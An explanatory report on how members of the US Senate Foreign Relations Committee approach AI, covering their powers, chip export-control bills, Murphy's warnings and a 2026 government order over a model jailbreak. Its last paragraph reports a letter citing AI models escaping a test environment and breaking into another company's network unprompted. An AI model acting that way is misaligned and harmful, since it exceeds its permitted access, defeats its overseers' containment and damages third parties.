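# What members of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee say about AI risk and governance

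## Who sits on the committee, and what can it decide about AI?

The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations is responsible for treaties, diplomacy, the State Department and foreign-policy bills. Its work now includes artificial intelligence, mainly because China is competing with the United States to build the most capable systems, and because any agreement between governments to limit those systems might come to the Senate as a treaty.

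Committee members repeatedly refer to frontier models and export controls. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large numbers of specialized processors. An export control is a legal rule that bars companies from sending a product or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government license first. The United States applies export controls to advanced AI chips, which are powerful enough to train or run frontier models.

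### The members in 2025 and 2026

Republicans hold 12 of the 22 seats and Democrats hold 10, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Committee Membership* page. The chairman is Jim Risch, a Republican from Idaho. In a statement on taking the post, which the committee published, he called China the most significant long-term risk to the United States that he had witnessed. He complained of stolen intellectual property but did not mention AI. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire is the ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party.

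The other Republicans are Pete Ricketts, Dave McCormick, Steve Daines, Bill Hagerty, John Barrasso, Mike Lee, Rand Paul, Ted Cruz, Rick Scott, John Curtis and John Cornyn. The other Democrats are Chris Coons, Chris Murphy, Tim Kaine, Jeff Merkley, Cory Booker, Brian Schatz, Chris Van Hollen, Tammy Duckworth and Jacky Rosen. Seven of the 22 members joined only in 2025, so about a third have no earlier record of work on the committee.

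None of the committee's seven subcommittees has AI in its name or remit. The closest is the subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity policy, chaired by Ricketts (Nebraska) with Coons (Delaware) as ranking member. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Subcommittees* page lists its responsibilities as relations with China and its neighbors, and cybersecurity and space policy worldwide. Murphy (Connecticut) is the senior Democrat on the Europe subcommittee, and Van Hollen (Maryland) is the senior Democrat on the one that oversees the State Department's management. Lee's subcommittee on international economic policy covers "technology transfer", which gives it a limited claim to oversee the movement of AI technology across borders.

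Todd Young, an Indiana Republican often mentioned in discussions of AI in the Senate, is a former member of the committee. *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2023) includes him on the roster, but he left in January 2025, when the 119th Congress began. Giant FM's *Senator Young receives committee assignments for 119th Congress* lists his four assignments for the new term as Intelligence (for the first time), Finance, Commerce and Small Business.

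### What the committee controls

The committee's firmest power is over treaties. Under its rules, printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure* (2025), it is the only committee in Congress responsible for them, because the House of Representatives has no role in approving treaties. Once the president submits a treaty, the committee can send it to the full Senate with a favorable recommendation, an unfavorable one or none, or it can take no action. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty the committee has not acted on stays with it from one Congress to the next. Inaction can therefore delay a treaty for years without anyone voting against it.

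If a treaty reaches the Senate floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which needs two thirds of those present and voting, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. They can attach reservations and other conditions to the resolution by simple majority, and these can affect how the United States interprets the treaty or carries it out. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement with another government. The committee also has jurisdiction over executive agreements and can hold hearings on them, but its members don't get a two-thirds vote in which they could defeat one.

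The committee also examines nominees for ambassador and senior State Department posts, some of which involve technology, before the full Senate votes on them. In June 2025 it held a hearing that considered Jacob Helberg for under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). In April 2026 it held a hearing on five nominees, including Adam Cassady for ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). Nominees have reason to answer members' questions because they need their votes, so these hearings are a useful chance to get the administration's technology diplomats on the record.

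Bills on foreign policy, foreign aid and international organizations also go to the committee. It can send a bill to the full Senate only if a majority of its members (12 of the current 22) are physically present, including at least one from each party, and most of those present agree. So in principle, a party could stop a bill if all its members stayed away.

The chairman can call a hearing, and the ranking member may pick as many non-governmental witnesses as the majority does. A subpoena for testimony or documents takes a majority vote of the committee, so the chairman could not subpoena an AI company's internal records alone. The chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can do so after notifying the ranking member, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

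### Why most AI bills go to other committees

The Senate refers bills to committees by subject, and Senate Rule XXV assigns export controls to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Banking also oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers those controls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, notes in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff that Foreign Relations has no jurisdiction over the bureau. In the House, by contrast, the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees the bureau and has advanced a bill that would let the president require export licenses for AI systems that endanger national security.

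The clearest case is S. 3374, the SAFE Chips Act, which would forbid the government to license exports of advanced chips to foreign adversaries. According to Congress's record for the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (2025), Ricketts introduced it on December 4, 2025 with Coons, Shaheen, McCormick, Tom Cotton and Andy Kim. Four of the six sit on Foreign Relations, including its ranking member and both leaders of its East Asia subcommittee, but the Senate sent the bill to Banking. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* explains that two committees can share a bill, but this ordinarily requires their agreement and the Senate's unanimous consent, so one objection is enough to prevent it.

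Rules for the companies that develop AI fall mainly to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles interstate commerce and science and technology policy. It also oversees the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. The Banking Committee, however, supervises the Commerce Department's work on export controls. According to a Future of Life Institute guide, the Homeland Security Committee advanced a bill that would make developers evaluate and guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The Judiciary Committee has held hearings on AI oversight. For Foreign Relations, the guide lists only one hearing on US leadership in AI and one report on cooperation with the European Union, whereas it lists bills for the other committees.

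Members who want to act on AI mostly do it outside this committee. They introduce bills, write to cabinet secretaries and company executives, and seek amendments to the defense authorization act, the annual law that sets US defense policy. Senators often attach unrelated measures to this act because it nearly always passes. Several members also sit on other committees that give them more direct influence over AI policy.

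| Senator | Other seat in 2025–26 | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Chairman, Commerce | Most bills on AI developers |
| Rand Paul (R-Kentucky) | Chairman, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Government use of AI, cybersecurity, subpoenas without a vote |
| Mike Lee (R-Utah) | Chairman, Energy and Natural Resources; member, Judiciary | National laboratories that do AI research |
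| Pete Ricketts (R-Nebraska) | Member, Banking | Export-control bills |
| John Curtis (R-Utah) | Member, Commerce | Bills on AI developers |
| Chris Coons (D-Delaware) | Senior Democrat, defense appropriations subcommittee | Military spending, including on AI |

Cruz's post is the most influential of these. He said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* that his committee has jurisdiction over forty percent of the economy. Ricketts also belongs to the committee that received his own chip bill, and the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) lists him on its subcommittee for national security and international trade. Deseret News (2024) reported the committee assignments of Utah's two senators, Lee and Curtis.

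### What changes in January 2027

Democrats flipped nine Republican seats in the election of November 3, 2026 and will take control of the Senate when the new Congress begins in January. Shaheen did not run again. Coons is set to succeed Risch as chairman, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). The choice is not yet formal, because parties settle committee posts informally in the weeks after an election and confirm them once the new Congress convenes, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Democrats who sat on a committee in the minority usually keep their seats, so Murphy and Van Hollen will probably remain.

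Coons will be able to decide which subjects get hearings and which bills come up for a vote. He will not control chip bills, which stay with the Banking Committee. CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026) includes Elizabeth Warren, now Banking's ranking member. Unlike treaties, bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors of S. 3374 will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law by January 3.

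The Republicans lose their chairmanships, including the ones in the table. Ricketts won re-election (Hubbard, 2026, *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects*), but he will no longer chair the East Asia subcommittee. The change matters more for Cruz, because the chairman of Commerce largely decides which AI bills that committee takes up.

The new Democratic majority will still need Republican help for anything ambitious. Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats before the election and gained nine, which gives them about 56. A treaty would therefore need around eleven Republican votes if every senator voted. The president can veto ordinary bills, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026), Democrats lack the numbers to override him. The shift is greatest for nominations, since a simple majority can now reject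 President Trump's choices for ambassador or for the State Department.

The division of AI work among committees may change. In late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee could give some Foreign Relations members a new place to work on AI, but it could also take attention away from the older committees.

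### How to read a senator's record

The committee seldom votes on AI, so most of the evidence for what its members think comes from their statements and the documents they have signed. Some of these commit a senator to a position much more firmly than others.

A remark in a hearing or an interview commits a senator least. It may be a question meant to draw out a witness or a reaction to that morning's news, and the senator can easily drop it later. An essay is better evidence of a senator's position because, although staff may well have drafted it, the senator chose the subject and signed a worked-out argument that opponents can quote back. But an essay can still call for "guardrails" without naming a rule that any company would have to follow.

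Joint letters are usually more specific, since they ask a named official or executive to do something. The signers agree on the request, but not necessarily on the reasons for it. A letter about chip sales might be signed by one senator who fears the Chinese military and another who mainly objects to how the president struck the deal.

Senators can be held to the legal text of a bill they sponsor or cosponsor. A cosponsor, a senator who formally adds their name to another senator's bill, publicly endorses its text but may have had little part in writing it and may cosponsor many other bills in the same term. The lead sponsor's office settles the wording, recruits the cosponsors and spends staff time on the bill. Ricketts is the lead sponsor of S. 3374, and Coons and Shaheen are cosponsors, so the bill is somewhat firmer evidence of his views than of theirs. However, most bills never reach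 a vote, and a senator can sponsor one knowing that they will probably never have to answer for its downsides.

A recorded vote is normally the strongest evidence, because it can change the law and the senator cannot easily disown it. It is more informative when the question is narrow, such as a single amendment about chips. A vote for the whole defense authorization act shows almost nothing about a senator's view of any one of its hundreds of provisions. When the Senate passes something by voice vote or unanimous consent, there is no list of names. When the Foreign Relations Committee votes on a measure by roll call, its report on the measure must show how each member voted. Absent members can vote by proxy, but only after learning what the matter is and asking for their vote to count.

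## How do members want to keep advanced AI technology from China?

Ricketts, Risch, Coons and Shaheen want Congress to pass tighter limits on technology sales to China. They argue that frontier models depend on computing power, or "compute", meaning the number and quality of a country's advanced AI chips. China cannot yet make enough of these chips, so the senators think the United States should refuse to sell it the best ones or the machines that make them.

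### The argument from computing power

Senator Chris Coons set out the argument in a resolution he introduced on November 6, 2025 with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who does not sit on the committee. Shaheen and McCormick were among the cosponsors. The resolution would express the Senate's opinion without changing any law. Coons's office announced it in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), which described the AI race as a matter of compute, talent and energy. The office conceded that China is ahead in energy but estimated that the United States has between 43 and 120 times as much computing power. The resolution's text, quoted in Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, says that China has invested more than $200 billion in chipmaking since 2014 but still has to smuggle advanced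 chips or buy them legally from the United States.

The sponsors want American companies to sell chips, cloud services and models to allies. They also want American buyers to get the newest chips before anyone in China does.

Ricketts and Coons made the same case at a December 2025 hearing of their East Asia subcommittee, MeriTalk reported. Coons cited testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China can make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, while the United States and its allies can make more than 10 million. The American designs are also more powerful. Coons called this advantage in chips the only critical one the United States has in AI.

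One of the witnesses, Chris Miller of Tufts University, agreed that China is unlikely to catch up in chips, but he also told the senators that Chinese engineers had devised models almost as good as American ones. If China can do that with a small fraction of the hardware, compute is a weaker barrier than the ratios suggest. The senators could answer that limiting a rival's chips matters most when its engineers are equally good. Neither argument shows how large a lead the controls can give the United States, and no one at the hearing estimated it in months or years.

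The four senators stress different things. Ricketts describes a zero-sum contest and worries most about China's military. Shaheen puts more weight on working with allies so that democracies, rather than authoritarian governments, lead in the technology. Risch talks about loopholes and protecting the American semiconductor industry. His state, Idaho, has a large stake in that industry, as the memory-chip maker Micron has its headquarters in Boise.

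### What Democrats objected to in 2025

The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then decided that summer to allow them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, had made the H20 as a weaker product for the Chinese market. On July 28 Coons and four other senior Democrats wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not, and they objected to using export controls as concessions in a trade negotiation. Shaheen is not among the signers listed in *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025), published by Senator Mark Warner's office.

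She did sign the next letter, on August 15, and so did Coons. By then Trump had described a deal in which Nvidia and AMD could sell chips to China if they paid the US government a 15 percent fee. The senators called this "a commission on a sale" to America's main competitor. They also objected that US export law forbids the government to charge fees in connection with license applications, according to *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

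About six months into Trump's term, Coons and Shaheen also joined a broader statement after reports that he had paused export controls to help secure a trade deal. *Murray, Senate Colleagues Release Joint Statement to Raise Alarm*, from Senator Patty Murray's office, also lists committee members Kaine, Schatz and Duckworth as signers. The statement covered Taiwan as well as chips, so it is less specific evidence than the two letters.

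Only Democrats signed these three documents, and they blamed the president by name. Ricketts made a similar demand when he and Coons introduced their chip bill that December, but he presented the bill as a way to put President Trump's own limits into law. That let Republicans support it without criticizing Trump, while Democrats could support it because they expected him to trade the limits away.

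### The SAFE Chips Act

The bill before the U.S. Congress would order the Secretary of Commerce to require a license for every export of an advanced AI chip to a "foreign adversary country", and then to deny every application. These countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban would also depend on where the buyer is based, so a data center in Malaysia could not receive the chips if its owner, or its owner's ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China.

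The text exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers, which would protect most sales of gaming graphics cards. It regulates the movement of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips that someone else owned abroad.

A chip counts as advanced if it falls under the existing control categories for AI chips, closely resembles one that does, or reaches any one of six performance limits. Three of the limits use "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Two of those three also use "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The other three limits concern how fast data moves between the chip and its memory, and between the chip and neighboring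 chips.

Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips show how the limits work. Nvidia lists the H20 at about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368 (148 times 16), and the newer H200 at about 989 trillion, for a score of roughly 15,800.

| Limit in the bill | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance of 4,800 | 2,368 | about 15,800 (over) |
| Processing performance of 2,400 and density of 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | about 15,800 and 19 (over) |
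| Processing performance of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | about 15,800 and 19 (over) |
| Memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 (over) |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |
| Both bandwidths combined, 5,000 gigabytes per second | 4,900 | 5,700 (over) |

The SAFE Chips Act would ban any chip that exceeds one of its six limits. The H200 exceeds five, while the H20 falls below all six, several of them narrowly. The limits were almost certainly set to exclude the H20 from the ban, since Senator Pete Ricketts's office, in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), describes the banned chips as more powerful than those the government was then licensing for sale. Coons had asked the administration in July to stop H20 sales, but the bill he sponsored in December would leave those sales to the administration's discretion.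 The bill would limit further loosening of export controls, but it is much milder than the letters.

The bill's ceiling would have prohibited the licenses that the administration granted for the H200 in May 2026.

For the first 30 months after the bill became law, the Commerce Department could not change the six limits. After that, it could raise them if a majority of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of government departments, approved. At least 30 days before publishing the change, the Commerce Secretary would have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but not Senate Foreign Relations. The briefing would have to cover how the change would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities, and how the United States would keep its lead in computing. Congress would have no veto over the change.

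### The MATCH Act

A ban on chip sales does less good if China can buy the machines to make its own. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the December hearing that China can design decent chips but cannot make them, and that keeping it that way depends entirely on keeping the equipment out. Ricketts and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who is not on the committee, announced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to deal with that problem. Risch and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, cosponsored it.

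Suppose SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, orders a lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. The machine uses deep ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. China cannot build an equivalent, so the Secretary of Commerce would designate such machines as "chokepoint" tools. Senator Pete Ricketts's office gives immersion machines of this kind as its example in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

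Designation under the bill would bar sales to any buyer in China, whether SMIC or an unknown firm. The only exception is for factories there that American or allied companies control, such as a plant belonging to a South Korean firm. Existing controls mostly restrict sales to particular companies, and Ricketts complains that Beijing gets around them by buying through front companies. The bill also names SMIC and four other Chinese chipmakers, which would face further restrictions on everything that US export rules cover, as well as on servicing and technical support.

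But ASML is a Dutch company, and the United States cannot simply forbid it to sell to China. The bill would therefore first give the US government 150 days to persuade the Netherlands to adopt matching controls, with a waiver if national security required more time. If the Dutch made no progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad if they use American software, technology or components. ASML would then need American permission to ship a machine from the Netherlands to China, even if Dutch law allowed the shipment.

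Machines that ASML has already delivered need regular maintenance, which the original bill banned outright. Negotiators have since softened the ban to let companies service restricted machines with permission from the United States, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). How much the bill slows Chinese chipmaking will depend partly on how often the Commerce Department grants that permission.

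### Objections and replies

Nvidia's main objection is strategic. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In the company's view, if American companies leave a market, their customers will buy from someone else, which in China would help domestic chipmakers grow. Huang also argued at the hearing that companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad where the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

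Ricketts and Coons would answer that China is already spending as much as it can on its own chips and still falls far short. The MATCH Act partly addresses the same objection for machines, since its country-wide ban covers only those that China cannot produce, although its restrictions on the five named chipmakers go further. China therefore has no ready substitute for the banned machines today, but the bill would strengthen its incentive to develop one.

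Recent sales figures weaken both sides' arguments. Less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A ban on the H200 would cost Nvidia very little, which undercuts the complaint about lost sales. It would also deny China very little, because Chinese companies were hardly buying the chip when they could. Nvidia has since stopped selling it there and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October.

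ASML has more to lose. China accounts for about 20 percent of its sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls could cut its 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The Dutch government rejects the bill as an unacceptable extension of American law beyond American borders. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, has argued that allies should settle export controls through consultation. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had replied to the Europeans that Congress was acting on its own.

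Ricketts argues that the present arrangement is unfair to American toolmakers. US law already forbids them to sell equipment that Dutch and Japanese companies can still supply, so American companies lose the business and China gets its machines anyway. His fairness argument is strong, but it does not address the Dutch complaint about sovereignty. Allies who feel coerced may also cooperate less on other controls, where the United States has no comparable leverage. Shaheen's emphasis on coordinating with allies fits the 150 days of diplomacy better than what would follow if diplomacy failed.

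American technology companies made a related argument in a letter to congressional leaders on September 3, 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the groups that signed it. They wrote that the MATCH Act would undermine diplomacy, but much of their criticism concerned a third measure, Cotton's Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry location tracking. They feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American products that Washington seemed to control. Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the bills.

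Later events have somewhat weakened the case made by the letter's signers. Nvidia and other companies had questioned whether tracking was technically feasible, but on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Three days later, Huang acknowledged to the Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The SAFE Chips Act has a gap here too, because refusing licenses does not stop smugglers who never apply for them.

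Beijing also protested in July, when Congress moved to add three chip measures to the defense authorization act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Critiques from CSIS and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, often come up in this debate, but they concern a different bill, the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote it to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. The SAFE Chips Act would instead impose a flat ban, so arguments against one bill may not apply to the other. The Senate included Banks's measure in its defense bill for fiscal 2026. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped in negotiations with the House.

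Opposition within the committee is hard to find. Eight of the 22 members were original sponsors of one of the two bills or signed one of the 2025 letters and statements: Ricketts, Risch, McCormick, Coons, Shaheen, Kaine, Schatz and Duckworth. The public opponents are mostly companies and foreign governments. But the other 14 members, who include Murphy and Van Hollen, may not have had to take a position. If the measures pass as part of the defense authorization act, senators may never vote on them separately.

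### Where the bills stand

The MATCH Act is close to becoming law, unlike the SAFE Chips Act. In September, Senate Republicans agreed to include the MATCH Act in a large package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, but the defense act then stalled until after the elections. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared two versions of the defense act in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The full House had passed one, but the other had got only as far as the Senate Armed Services Committee. Negotiators had to reconcile them, and the GAIN AI Act was dropped at that stage a year earlier.

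A scandal at Nvidia changed the politics of chip exports. Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned, and on December 3 a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

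Ricketts was among Huang's harshest questioners at the Banking Committee's hearing that day. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told Huang he did not believe a word he said and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The exchange was mostly about what Huang had told his board, so it adds little to Ricketts's case for export controls.

Shortly before that hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding three bills to the final defense act: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act. His was the last agreement needed, according to people familiar with the talks whom الاقتصادية cited. Congress still has to pass the defense act and Trump has to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have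 to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. That estimate now looks low, since the bills have got through the negotiations that sank the GAIN AI Act.

The SAFE Chips Act is not among the three, but the AI Overwatch Act would impose some of the same restrictions. It would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes those sales anyway. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, a provision that McCormick supports and that the SAFE Chips Act lacks. Its automatic chip ban is weaker than the one in the SAFE Chips Act, because it would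 start one chip generation later and last for a shorter time.

Ricketts and Coons would therefore still have a reason to reintroduce their bill in January. If it became law in early 2027 with its 30-month bar unchanged, no administration could loosen the limits until mid-2029, several months after Trump leaves office.

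## What dangers do members see in AI, and what rules do they want for its developers?

Sponsors of the chip bills mostly worry about what China could do with advanced AI, while Chris Murphy worries more about what American companies will do with it at home. He has described a wide range of dangers, but other members have been more specific about rules for developers. Their proposals range from Chris Van Hollen's mandatory testing to Ted Cruz's plan to let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.

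### Murphy's warnings

Murphy visited Silicon Valley in March 2025 and met AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics. His aide told Axios that the companies and investors told him beating China was worth any sacrifice. Murphy was skeptical, and in June he published an essay accusing the industry of a "fraud" on the American people. He wrote that companies were racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He dismissed their talk of ethics as "whitewash".

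The essay's main prediction was about jobs. In excerpts released by his office, Sen. Chris Murphy wrote that job losses would be "massive and devastating", that AI would create too few new jobs to replace those lost, and that companies would move many of the new ones to lower-wage countries.

Employment studies from 2026 only partly support him. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI probably explains part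 of the decline.

So far, any harm seems to fall mainly on people starting their careers. Murphy was writing about more capable systems than most employers have used, and these studies can't rule out the losses he expects. But his case for losses on that scale rested largely on "common sense".

His second concern is AI's effect on human relationships. In a 2025 speech at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, Murphy warned that "robot friends" would replace real ones and leave young people more isolated, according to *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI*, from Sen. Chris Murphy's office. He also acknowledged that AI would speed up medical advances and make production cheaper.

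At a 2026 Senate hearing on AI in schools, Murphy, speaking as the father of two teenagers, said that children had already outsourced critical thinking, friendship and even moral advice to AI. He asked whether experts should have to approve AI products before teachers use them, to check that each one helps with teaching and isn't mainly built to increase its own use. This is one of his more specific ideas for a rule, but he put it to a witness as a question and did not offer a bill.

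The witness, Erin Mote, shared some of his concern but thought much depends on how schools use AI. According to the transcript from Sen. Chris Murphy's office, she said that learning rose by about 4.5 percentage points when a person worked with a student without AI, and by 10 points when AI gave that person data and hints. She didn't name the study. If the figures hold up, they are a reason to prefer an approval process to a general ban, because approval could let schools keep the tools that work.

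Murphy also objects to the industry's political power. In Paris he said the industry had "fully captured" the Trump administration. One reason he gives is that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman embraced regulation when they visited Congress, then backed away from it after Trump returned to office. Their reversal fits his charge that companies put profit first, but "fully captured" is hard to defend after June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its leading models offline.

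Murphy wrote less in his essay about AI escaping human control. He said every executive he met had admitted to building a machine they "could not understand or control". These admissions differ, because a company may be unable to explain a model's answer but still able to shut the model down. He didn't name the executives or say which of the two each had admitted. His warning that Americans might "destroy ourselves along the race route" referred to lost jobs and damaged values.

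The usual reply to Murphy, including from OpenAI and the Trump administration, is that heavy regulation would let China win. He answers that China has regulated AI since 2021 and still produced DeepSeek, which he considers cutting-edge. The example shows that a country can have both AI rules and strong AI companies, though any particular American rule could still be a heavy burden on companies. Murphy himself said in Paris that China's rules were lighter than the European Union's.

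He also said in *TIME100 AI 2025* that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it (Perrigo, 2025).

### Todd Young and the Senate's AI roadmap

Before Murphy wrote his essay, the Senate had tried to agree on a general approach to AI. Todd Young, then on the committee, led that effort with then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich, and South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds.

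In 2023 the group organized nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and the press, where senators could question executives such as Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as well as outside experts. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense, according to The Washington Times (2024). They also wanted committees to work on protecting children online and testing self-driving vehicles, and to consider banning uses such as social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior.

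The roadmap contained no bill and left each committee to write its own. When someone asked Young that month whether Congress would pass a large bill, he replied, "Not in the really near term."

In 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Schumer to open the meetings and publish their materials. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access but left the public unable to judge what the executives said. They complain that the roadmap emphasized funding, said little about guardrails and mentioned data centers only once. They also partly blame the secrecy for Congress's later failure to pass AI bills, arguing that neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them.

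Their complaint about access is fair, since the Senate never published a full record of what the executives told its members. Their explanation for the failed bills is weaker, because three bills on AI and elections went through an ordinary committee and still did not become law. The Senate Rules Committee advanced those bills, which included limits on "deepfake" depictions of candidates, on the day the roadmap came out. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

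Young's other work from that period suggests he favors testing and standards over penalties. In April 2024 he cosponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill led by Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, that would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The institute developed voluntary standards and tested models with companies' cooperation.

### Coons and the June 2026 export order

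By 2026 the federal government was restricting individual models without a law written for that purpose. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

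The department first cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. The company restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on June 26, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

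Coons and four other Democrats objected in an August 3 letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand led the letter, and Adam Schiff, Mark Warner and Mark Kelly also signed. The senators accepted that the administration might have had a real security concern but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They argued mainly that if Washington can switch off an American model without notice, customers will plan around that risk, and some will choose Chinese models.

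Part of their evidence is weak. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that shows investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

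The senators also took the dangers of the models seriously, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. In the letter, they supported action on "misalignment", which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

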